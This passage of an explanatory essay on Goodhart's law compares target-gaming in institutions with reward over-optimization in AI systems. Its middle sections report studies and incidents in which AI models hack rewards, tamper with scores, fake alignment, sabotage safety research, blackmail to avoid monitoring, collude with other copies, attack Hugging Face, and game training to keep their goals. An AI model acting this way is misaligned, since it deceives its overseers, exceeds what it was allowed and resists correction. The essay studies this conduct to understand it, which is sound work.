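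If simple, normally distributed selection error were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal divergence, which occurs as the language model moves toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might make the straight-line mistake of scoring longer answers higher even where extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models produced a smaller *β*, and more training data also helped. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

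Later work extends these results. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similar declines occur in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, it grows roughly in proportion to

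√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, more optimization brings no further benefit, because the data cannot tell the system which of the remaining answers are better.

One test of this theory used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the amount of data, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score closely followed √log *M*. For the smallest reward model, log *M* fitted about equally well, but √log *M* fitted better for the two larger ones. Under the theory, that 500-fold increase in data raises the peak score by only about 40 percent. Developers can therefore postpone over-optimization by collecting more data, but the returns diminish quickly.

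Both experiments used a gold model in place of human judgment, so they could not detect cases where that model was wrong. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not retrain a language model. Gao and colleagues warned that their systems were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for systems that could.

### Optimizing less

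If harm lies at the extremes, a system could aim for a good option rather than the best one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized this idea as the quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10 percent.

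Suppose human planners would propose 60 hours of company once in 1,000 proposals. A system that maximized predicted benefit would always choose it. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10 percent would choose it once in 100 times, because discarding the other 90 percent makes each remaining proposal ten times as likely. The same reasoning limits the expected amount of any harm, foreseen or not, to ten times what choosing at random from the planners' proposals would cause. If the quantilizer draws from the top 1 percent, the limit is 100 times.

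The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and a distribution of human behavior includes some terrible actions. The risk also accumulates with each choice. A system that made 100 such choices would have a 63 percent chance of picking 60 hours at least once. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They also give up the benefits of good but unusual plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers would lose too much performance to be a worthwhile safeguard.

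Early stopping lets the system optimize normally but ends the process before performance on the true goal declines. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied when this is possible, using small simulated worlds such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a reward. They paired true rewards with imperfect ones and found that harder optimization of the imperfect reward eventually lowered the true one in 19.3 percent of experiments. The pairs were random, so this figure does not estimate how often real measures fail.

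In their geometric explanation, each possible way of behaving is a point inside a solid with flat faces. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the measure fastest. When the point hits a face, it has to slide along that face, which may take it away from the true goal. With each further turn, the measure rises more slowly and the danger grows.

Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the measure and the true goal, much like the angle in Baker's model of bonuses, is at most *θ*. Karwowski and colleagues prove that she should stop when

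gain in the measure per unit of movement < sin *θ* × the fastest possible gain

If the angle between the measure and the true goal is 30 degrees, for instance, the developer should stop once the measure rises at less than half its fastest possible rate. In experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to work for every goal within the angle, so it often stops optimization while the actual goal is still improving. If the developer underestimates the angle, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

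Neth considers a simpler rule he calls "chill optimization", which is to stop when things start to get worse, improve the measure and begin again. The rule requires no angle or base distribution, but people must notice the decline, tell whether the system caused it, and be able to switch the system off. The foresters could not have followed it, because the damage came generations later.

### Can AI reach extremes that institutions cannot?

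Neth gives two reasons to expect worse from AI: developers optimize AI systems very hard, and a single system may act on a planetary scale. People can reach extremes without AI, as the chickens show, but breeders took half a century to make a bird four and a half times as heavy, and they had a chance to notice the birds' weak legs in every generation. Institutions usually meet more resistance than the breeders did, because budgets run out, staff object and the public complains.

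How fast an AI system could reach an extreme depends on what it controls. It can search for unusual answers within a single training run, which is why over-optimization has appeared first in text. But people's bodies and friendships change no faster with advice from an AI system than with advice from a person. An AI system that promoted health would have to wait for results much as the ACCORD doctors did, unless it relied on predictions, which would be least reliable at the extremes.

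Greater ability does not necessarily make the problem worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger language model did not over-optimize sooner, though they compared only two sizes. A more capable system may also recognize that 60 hours of company is absurd, but that helps only if the system cares about the people concerned.

Testing may also be falsely reassuring. *Embedded Agency* suggests that different kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear as optimization increases, with selection error first and extremal divergence later. A system could then look safe in every trial its developers ran and fail when they gave it more computing power or more control. And if one system pushed everyone's lives in the same direction at once, there would be no comparison group.

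## Can gaming return when the optimizer is a machine?

Animals can come to behave in ways that defeat a measure they know nothing about, if breeders keep choosing the ones that score best. The same could happen with a machine, even though it has no salary or career and might seem as incapable of gaming a measure as the cows and chickens that breeders pushed to extreme yields.

### Birds that harm their cage-mates

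Suppose a farmer keeps nine hens to a cage, and a hen with peaceful cage-mates lays 20 eggs a month. An aggressive hen lays one more egg by taking extra food, and causes each of the others to lay half an egg less.

| Aggressive hens in the cage | Eggs from each aggressive hen | Eggs from each peaceful hen | Cage total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 180 |
| 1 | 21 | 19.5 | 177 |
| 5 | 19 | 17.5 | 165 |
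| 9 | 17 | – | 153 |

In any mixed cage, the aggressive hens lay one and a half more eggs than the peaceful ones. If aggression is inherited, a farmer who breeds from the best layers will spread aggression through his flock and end up with fewer eggs. He would breed it out by choosing hens from the most productive cages instead.

In 1996, the geneticist William Muir published the results of selecting real hens in whole groups. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes how he housed each family together in nine-bird cages and kept or rejected the family based on the group's performance. Deaths fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens in single-bird cages. Muir compared his birds with an unselected line, so the experiment shows that choosing groups removed the harm, but not whether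 choosing individuals had caused it. People still often cite it as proof that choosing the best individual layers produces hens that kill other hens.

*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment in which researchers restricted Japanese quail's access to food and bred two lines for weight at six weeks. In one line they counted only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and in the other they also counted its effects on its cage-mates. After 23 rounds of selection, the first line had gained no weight, and its deaths had risen by about 0.32 per hatch. Increasingly harmful effects from cage-mates had cancelled the gains from the birds' own genes. The second line had gained about half a gram per hatch.

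The breeders' choices produced behavior in the quail that a motive would produce in people. Strictly, this was not gaming, since no bird knew that its behavior defeated the breeders' purpose. It also doesn't help to ask what a quail would have done if it had cared only about the score. Training an AI system is similar. Engineers score its outputs and strengthen whatever tendencies produced the high scores, whether or not the system has any notion of a score.

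One danger in the cages does not apply to a single optimizer. If every user had a separate assistant, and developers kept copying the assistants whose users did best, they might favor assistants that won jobs for their own users at other users' expense. A single system scored on everybody's welfare would not raise its score by moving a job from one user to another.

However, knowing what training rewarded does not tell us what the trained system will pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an earlier case in which engineers rewarded a system for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A system rewarded for a friendship score might likewise pursue friendship, the score, or something else that accompanied both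 in training.

### When a system can change its own score

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small simulated world to work out when a system has reason to interfere with its own reward. The system pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid, and a program rewards it according to

reward = *a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area)

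The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the right values are *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. By mistake, the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the system walks past the user, the user corrects the values. But two squares on the grid also let the system switch the values itself. The system's behavior depends on the goal it pursues.

| What the system pursues | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Sets both values to 1 and collects diamonds and rocks |
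| Outcomes that its present rule favors, allowing for later changes to the rule | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Outcomes that its present rule favors, ignoring later changes to the rule | Neither avoids the user nor touches the values, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| The user's intended goal, with corrections as evidence about it | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

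If the goal area held one diamond and two rocks, the system that switched the values would receive a reward of 3 for work the user would score at −1.

A system can also falsify the information that goes into the formula instead of changing the formula itself. In a variant of the grid, the program counts the diamonds in the system's view, and the system can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Writing false entries in a friendship diary would be the same kind of tampering, and it would help only a system that pursued the score.

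Everitt and colleagues consider systems that judge plans by their present rule and ignore later changes to it. They show that such a system has no reason to interfere with the rule as long as the rule affects the world only through the system's own actions. That condition fails if other people can read the rule, for instance, and the system might then have reason to rewrite it to look cooperative.

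The system that avoids the user and collects rocks follows its rule and falsifies nothing, so it does not fit the usual picture of a cheat. Suppose a system sincerely pursued only health and knowledge because its designers forgot to include friendship. It would have no reason to falsify a reading, but it would have a reason to stop the designers from adding friendship later, since that would divert effort from the other two goods. The system and its designers would then have a conflict of interest, though neither would be acting selfishly.

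This analysis of incentives does not show which of these aims training will produce. Everitt and colleagues wrote that the systems of their day mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but that is no longer true.

### How cheating spreads

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the job the score is meant to measure. METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes models that did this on its tests in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). It read the models' written reasoning and concluded that they knew users did not want them to cheat. Unlike the quail, then, these models were gaming in the full sense, and they did so without any financial incentive.

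*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, examines the effects of such cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) summarize it in *Shallow Beliefs*. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks with exploitable flaws in the scoring. The models that learned to exploit them also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

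Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could exploit to pass, then watched how it behaved in unrelated situations. In one, it could blackmail somebody to stop a company from introducing an AI monitoring system. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain a larger role by framing a colleague. Misbehavior rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in the runs where it never learned to.

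Changing the wording of the training instructions prevented most of this. When the instructions told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. This technique is called "inoculation prompting".

Jose and Stastny also tried to instill the same idea beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model trained without the documents. Its overall misbehavior scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs with neither the documents nor the reassuring instructions.

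Other results are less consistent, so although cheating can spread, nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues, in another replication, measured no benefit from inoculation prompting. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* gives striking examples of wider misbehavior, but they are hand-picked, and not every training run showed high rates. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes a model that took harmful actions without adopting a villainous character and showed no misbehavior on some of the tests from Anthropic's study.

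### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible because of errors in the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

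The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but they kept going because they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer reached by the wrong route. OpenAI had installed no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had.

METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and for about 60 this seemed to be the main motive. About 30 seemed mainly to want solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had good reason to find out how the scoring worked, while one that cared about testing security honestly would have reported that its task was impossible.

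But concern for their own scores does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that could wreck their own attempt in order to give the others information, though in several cases they had little to lose because they thought their own result was already spoiled. The agents also shared discoveries freely, and METR saw no sign that they tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. They often mentioned helping "peers" in their reasoning. Many recognized that the attack lay outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

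When employees cover for each other, their interests conflict with their institution's, even if each employee is generous. Something similar seems to have happened here. This matters for the idea of a single optimizer because "one system" can mean thousands of copies working at once. A developer who used some copies to check the welfare figures of others would be relying on the copies not to help each other.

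The evidence has weaknesses. METR relied on AI models to classify the agents' motives and had no time to check the results carefully. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how training had produced the behavior, and could remove confidential material. METR acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. In comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, some readers objected that a report on such terms was not independent. Another reader blamed the test, since an agent with an impossible task can succeed only by cheating. Impossible tasks probably contributed, but they cannot be the whole explanation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented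 dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Habit, imitation or an aim of its own

A system with nothing to gain might still behave like this out of habit. If looking for weaknesses in the scoring was often rewarded in training, the system may do it whenever it gets stuck, without weighing the consequences. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing the consequences of an action from giving them weight when choosing. It suggests that the models in recent incidents knew the consequences but gave them too little weight after a long effort to overcome an obstacle.

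Another possibility is that models imitate human writing. Language models learn from text in which people who cheat in one way often do other bad things. On this account, a model that learns to cheat also picks up the other traits of people who cheat. The effect of inoculation prompting fits this well, because the instruction changes what the cheating means without stopping it. In another experiment that fits, Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, and when the model later learned to hack, it expressed those views. Self-interest would not explain that result. Imitation explains less well why some models take harmful actions without any sign of a villainous character.

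A system might also have acquired the aim of getting reward. It would then use its beliefs about the scoring to work out how to get it, even when those beliefs were wrong. OpenAI has described how a model may correctly recognize a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that following them will earn the reward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also put great effort into satisfying a check that did not exist. Behavior that depends on a belief about the scorer looks more like the pursuit of an aim than a fixed habit, although a habit of reasoning about scorers could produce the same behavior.

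A model could also game its training for some aim other than reward. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes consider how their present behavior will affect later versions of themselves, and in some cases describe those versions as their own future selves. A model that reasoned this way might behave well during training to protect goals it already had. If those goals were bad, it would preserve them, much as the system on the grid stayed away from the user and went on collecting rocks. It would also be looking beyond its current score, like the Soviet managers who held back output.

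A model's ordinary behavior rarely shows which explanation is right, because a habit, an imitation and an aim can all produce the same action. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about its graders and check whether its behavior changes to match. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* gives a harmless example, in which the model believes that the company's leaders prefer single quotation marks but the automatic grader scores double ones higher. A model that switches to double marks is following the grader. But the method instills these beliefs with artificial documents, and Jose and Stastny found that a model can state such a belief and still respond to later training as if it didn't hold it. If the instilled beliefs are shallow, the test could miss a real interest in reward.

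The right remedy depends on whether the system games its score out of habit, by imitation, or because it aims to raise the score. Developers could weaken a habit by removing impossible tasks and exploitable scoring from training. If the system is imitating, a few words of instruction may keep the gaming from spreading. A system that aimed at its score would keep looking for new ways to raise it, so developers would have to secure the score or change the aim. Wang and Huang's model of incomplete contracts assumes a value for how strongly the score drives a system, and these experiments are early attempts to find out what determines that strength.

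None of the explanations involves wages, tiredness, or fear of dismissal. Developers have reason to watch for a preference for the score over the goal, loyalty among copies of a system, and resistance to correction, but not to expect failures that come only from those causes, such as shirking or a surgeon's dread of a run of bad luck.

### Colombia's poverty score

Even a system with none of these faults has to get its information from people. In the early 1990s, Colombia's government created the Census of the Poor to decide who should receive help. Interviewers asked families about their housing, schooling and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, people who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about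 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

At first, many voters thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped before local elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave local officials the scoring formula. From 1998, the number of people just above 47 fell sharply compared with the number just below, and the gap widened in the following years. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody's benefits were at stake, showed no break at 47.

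Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and mostly got the same results, so the program had calculated correctly from false information. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day. They lived in different neighborhoods, but all had the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31. Nationwide, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 percent of them had scores below the cutoff.

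The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, but only in interviews from the six months before an election. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people, in a country of some 40 million, had their scores lowered, at a cost of about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. In the version published in 2011, they accept that culture contributes to corruption but stress the role of information and incentives.

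An official who cared only about helping the poorest would not have invented 45,000 interviews, though he might have lowered the score of a family he knew was in need. Camacho and Conover point out that if most beneficiaries really were in need, the manipulation did some good, and the formula was partly at fault. An official who wanted votes had a reason to lower scores wherever doing so would win support.

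People gamed the program even though it had no interests of its own. An AI system in its place could easily have spotted thousands of identical interviews, but it would have had much more trouble detecting a careful lie about one family's income. An optimizer that sincerely tried to promote friendship would have the same problem if it sent visitors to people who reported having few friends, because anyone who wanted a visitor would have a reason to underreport their friends.

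### Setting a rule that people will respond to

Hardt and colleagues turned this problem into a game in *Strategic Classification* (2015). The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and changes his features if acceptance is worth the effort or expense. The Jury wants to accept the people who really qualify, so it has to choose a rule that still works after people respond to it.

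Suppose people's true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 50 or more deserve a place on a course. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses the same cutoff and points out that a pass mark of 50 would be perfectly accurate if nobody manipulated anything. Now suppose a place is worth enough for people to inflate their scores by up to ten points.

| Actual pass mark | Pass mark people expect | Who gets the wrong result |
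|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | People with true scores from 40 to 50, who get in |
| 60 | 60 | Nobody |
| 60 | 50 | People with true scores from 50 to 60, who are left out |

With a published pass mark of 60, everyone who deserves a place can reach the mark and nobody else can. But people with true scores between 50 and 60 have to inflate their scores to get the places they deserve, and any of them who refuse on principle are rejected. The rule also relies on everyone being able to inflate by the same amount. If well-connected people could add 20 points, those with true scores of 40 or more would get in.

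Keeping the rule secret to prevent gaming can backfire. In the last row of the table, the Jury has allowed for inflation that never happens, because people with true scores from 50 to 60 think they have already passed. Secrecy therefore causes as many mistakes as publishing a pass mark of 50. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that a Jury that hides its rule can go wrong by assuming that people will respond almost as if they knew it.

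Secrecy works better when people have no idea what the scoring rule is and don't try to change their scores. Colombia began a second Census of the Poor in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. These changes made it harder for officials to aim at the cutoff, but they did not stop families from hiding possessions, since anyone can guess that looking poorer will help.

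### Who chooses the list

The developers of an AI system have salaries, careers and competitors, so they can introduce the kind of conflict found in schools and hospitals. Suppose two companies' systems promote health and friendship, and independent surveys score the results out of ten. The first company's system gets 9 for health and 3 for friendship, and the second's gets 6 and 7. With equal weights, the second system wins by 6.5 to 6. If health has a weight of 0.8 and friendship 0.2, the first wins by 7.8 to 6.2. The first company could therefore take the lead by adopting a list that gives more weight to health, without changing its system or falsifying any scores.

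A developer who cared only about people's welfare would set the weights before seeing which system they favored, while one who cared only about the published total would choose whatever weights raised it. The AI system might do exactly what its developers asked in either case, so testing its motives would not reveal that the weights had been chosen to raise the total.

Developers often influence how outsiders' tests are applied to their own products. The developer of the AI model *GLM-5.3* discloses on the model's page that, for part of one benchmark, it replaced the original checks against cheating with inspection by a language model, because the checks could reject valid solutions. That may have been a sensible correction, but the same company built the model, changed the checks and published the score, much as English hospitals supplied the figures for their own star ratings.

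A regulator who set the list and tested the systems would be in the Jury's position, with the developers as contestants. If she announced that she would measure friendship by hours of company, developers could train their systems to fill people's evenings with company. If she kept the whole list secret, the public would not know which goods a system was promoting for them. She could publish the goods and their weights but hold back the cases and surveys she used for testing, as examiners publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. Developers could still guess at the cases and surveys, so she would need to change them often.

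## How far can the institutional record be trusted as a guide to AI?

Many of the best-known institutional cases became famous because they went wrong. A target that backfires makes a better story than one that shortens a hospital waiting list. Suppose that one target in ten backfires, and that writers are 20 times as likely to retell a backfire as a success. Failures would then make up 69 percent of the stories. Anyone who estimated the risk from those stories would repeat the mistake the charities made with small schools, when they looked at only one end of the ranking. Some of the stories may also be untrue.

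### The cobra story

In the usual version of the cobra story, the British in colonial Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. When officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, and the city had more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert popularized the story in a 2001 book, and "cobra effect" became a common name for policies that backfire. John and colleagues list the story among their examples and cite only Siebert for it. Yet *Cobra skin and rat tails* (The Week, 2019) and *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) both report that little historical evidence supports it.

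*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, traces the story that people bred cobras for a government reward through newspapers and government files. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, began to pay two annas for each venomous snake killed. The monthly count rose from 74 in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later. In May 1873, after spending £15,728 in a year, the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. That September a newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras for the money. The newspaper's writer doubted it, because the province had so much scrubland that people could catch as many snakes as they liked.

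By 1877 officials in Bombay were arguing that higher rewards would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, though they cited no case of it. Ten years later the Bombay government asked the local natural history society about the practice, and the society's secretary called breeding in captivity "highly improbable". He thought the rumor came from people who found snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim rewards for the young. This added no cobras, but it may have raised the number of snakes turned in more than it reduced the danger, since many hatchlings would have died anyway.

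The allegations that Friends of Snakes Society quotes do not concern Delhi or mention anyone releasing snakes. The society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, but it has an interest in defending snakes, and missing records do not prove that nobody bred cobras. It also cites Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office, who wrote in 1891 that breeding snakes would never pay. The society finds him especially credible because he supported bounties, but that support gave him a reason to dismiss an objection to them. Even so, the evidence for the cobra farms is only rumor.

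Losing this case does little to weaken the evidence that such failures can happen, because the Hanoi rat farms are much better documented, but it matters more for judging how often they happen. Another popular story is about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners counted nails, and one gigantic nail when they weighed them, though John and colleagues themselves call it apocryphal. Such stories illustrate how a target could fail, but they don't show how common or serious such failures are.

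### Targets that worked

Some of the best evidence that targets can work comes from the English hospitals whose gaming Bevan and Hood documented. In 2000 the government set a maximum wait of 18 months for planned hospital treatment, to take effect by March 2001. It then reduced the limit in steps to six months by December 2005. Scotland kept its limit at 12 months until 2003, did not publish each hospital's waiting times and put much less pressure on managers.

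Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, estimated the effect of the targets by subtracting the change in waiting times in Scotland from the change in England. The estimated reduction was 13 days on average, and much larger among the longest waits.

They also looked for the damage that critics had predicted. English hospitals treated more planned cases, with no apparent fall in emergency care and no sign that they were treating patients near the time limit ahead of others. Some measures of quality improved. But hospitals did manipulate the waiting lists by removing some patients and suspending others, which meant moving them to a separate list for patients who were not ready for treatment. That list did not count toward the target. On the measures available, this manipulation did not harm patients' health.

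The comparison holds only if waits in the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way, but Scotland was reorganizing its health service at the time. National averages can also hide serious local harm. The 25 people who lost their sight after one hospital delayed follow-up appointments would hardly affect national figures for emergency admissions or length of stay.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, also found large gains under the four-hour target for emergency departments. In data from all 155 English hospital trusts, waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the suggested harmful side effects. This is hard to reconcile with the reports of canceled operations and patients kept in ambulances, unless those practices were too local or too brief to show up in national data.

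*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examines how a waiting-time target affected deaths, which hospitals cannot reduce by misreporting waits. The target required hospitals to deal with 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours, later 95 percent (NBER, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*). Departures bunched just before the limit, and the researchers used this bunching to estimate what would have happened without the target. It shortened the waits it affected by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them, which Gruber and colleagues regard as a distortion of medical decisions. Yet mortality fell by 14 percent, and their analysis of patient illness and hospital crowding suggests that the shorter waits caused the fall.

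In the ambulance records, a spike at eight minutes was a sign of false figures, but in emergency departments, bunching at four hours was associated with fewer deaths. Bunching therefore shows that people responded to a target, but not whether patients were harmed.

Other countries have had mixed results. An evidence brief from the NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation cites a 2021 systematic review that found less crowding and lower mortality after hospitals introduced such targets, though most of the studies were observational and their quality varied. In New Zealand, which had a six-hour target, researchers found extensive gaming in four health districts. Some hospitals recorded patients as discharged to short-stay units that existed only in name.

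The successes need the same test as the failures. A manager who cared only about the waiting list could have suspended every patient who was close to the limit and moved staff out of emergency care. English managers suspended a few patients this way and apparently moved no staff, so something other than the target must have protected emergency patients, perhaps doctors' concern for them or managers' fear of a scandal. Propper and colleagues suggest that a prominent target can work like a shared mission when people widely agree that performance must improve. If so, the good results depended partly on motives that an AI system may lack, and they do not show that a system pursuing only its score would do as well.

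### Two centuries of measurement

Ben Garfinkel objects that life has improved since the Industrial Revolution, even as societies have used more and more measures and pursued them harder. This would be very surprising if pursuing a measure usually destroyed what it stood for.

The institutional record has not been disastrous, partly because people notice absurd results. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig had a computer plan his diet. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. The computer was optimizing a badly specified version of a welfare good, but it did no harm because Dantzig checked its answers before following them.

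The trend does not show how much good the measures themselves did, since vaccines and cheap energy could have made people better off despite much foolish measurement. But the alternative to a measure was often the judgment of an official who might be prejudiced or corrupt, so an imperfect measure could still be an improvement.

Improvement is not guaranteed. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives the example of farming. Communities that adopted it grew larger and displaced their neighbors, but arguably had worse health for thousands of years because of epidemics, hard labor and poorer diets. Some researchers dispute the skeletal evidence for this. No community could easily go back, because it would have lost out to its neighbors and hunting and gathering could no longer have fed its population.

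Clarke's subject is Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems that pursue easily measured goals run a very large part of the economy. He gives five reasons why people might fail to correct them:

- Anyone who gave up such a system would fall behind competitors.
- The companies that profited from it would lobby against regulation.
- The official figures would look excellent, so critics would have only a vague sense that something was wrong.
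- People would have lost the skills needed to replace it.
- The systems themselves might resist.

He finds precedents for each of these but calls them far from decisive evidence.

Clarke's example of CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime, shows how hard crime figures can be to interpret. These figures affect officers' promotion and pay. According to Clarke, reported crime in New York was down by 80 percent one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Even by their account, crime had fallen a great deal. But Clarke thinks the pressure to improve the figures may still have left cities less safe than they would have been without it, since other successful policies began at the same time and could explain the fall.

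Garfinkel's objection is strong evidence against the idea that measures generally ruin what they measure. It is less reassuring about a system that acts on its own answers, because people have less chance to object. Dantzig would have been in that position if his computer had also bought and served the food.

### Is there a single mechanism?

John and colleagues argue that the institutional cases are examples of a much wider phenomenon, proxy failure. In their account, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy, and neither the regulator nor the agents need a mind. Some marsupial mothers, for instance, bear more young than they have teats. In one observation, 18 newborn opossums reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. Speed in reaching a teat serves as a proxy for health, and the young have evolved exceptionally strong forearms for the race. A weak infant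 that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly. The brain similarly uses dopamine as a proxy for the value of an action. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain overvalues taking them.

They propose that pressure toward failure arises whenever rewards or selection depend on the proxy and there are many ways to raise it that do not serve the goal equally well. An AI system trained on a welfare score would meet both conditions. As with the quail, the pressure would exist even if nobody gamed the score on purpose.

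But pressure does not always lead to failure, and by "failure" they mean any divergence between proxy and goal, even a harmless one. They expect the divergence to stay small when the regulators also face selection. Suppose a sales department judges its staff by the number of calls they make, so the staff keep their calls short and sell less. If revenue falls, the firm's managers have a reason to step in, and if they do nothing, the firm may go bankrupt. Where regulators face few such constraints, as in some public institutions, the divergence can last and grow.

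Competition would give an AI company only part of this protection. Customers would leave if its system filled their evenings with unwelcome company, but they might stay if it flattered them. John and colleagues accept that profit is itself an imperfect proxy for welfare.

Their account gives good reason to expect the pressure in AI, but it does not predict how much harm would follow. One important step is the claim that the same actions are less likely to be best for both proxy and goal in a more complex system. They acknowledge that this claim still needs rigorous testing. Grouping all the cases together also hides differences that matter in practice. A retest exposed the cheating in Chicago, but checking the accuracy of heart traces would not have revealed the harm done by the arrhythmia drugs.

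The journal printed the article with about 20 commentaries. In one of them, *Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses*, Ullman and Bridgers argued that the article's account leaves out deliberate misunderstanding. A genie in a folk tale knows what the wisher means but grants the wish in another sense. Explaining the goal better would not help with such an agent, because it already understands the goal.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argued in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* that a varied and changing pool of agents limits the damage from proxy failure. If ten schools teach in ten different ways, a method that raises only test scores harms only one school, and the others provide a comparison. A single AI system with a single list would offer neither advantage. In their response, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, John and colleagues discussed diversity and how one can speak of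 goals in systems without minds.

### What institutions hide and what AI developers can test

Conscience, law, tight budgets and inertia keep most institutions from pursuing a measure as hard as they could. These restraints can make a bad measure look tolerable. Suppose an hour of teaching adds one point to both learning and test scores, while an hour of drill adds two points to scores and nothing to learning. A conscientious teacher who spends 90 hours teaching and 10 drilling produces 90 points of learning and a score of 110. An AI system that pursued only the score would drill for all 100 hours, producing a score of 200 and no learning. The teacher's record would therefore be a poor guide to what the system would do under the same measure.

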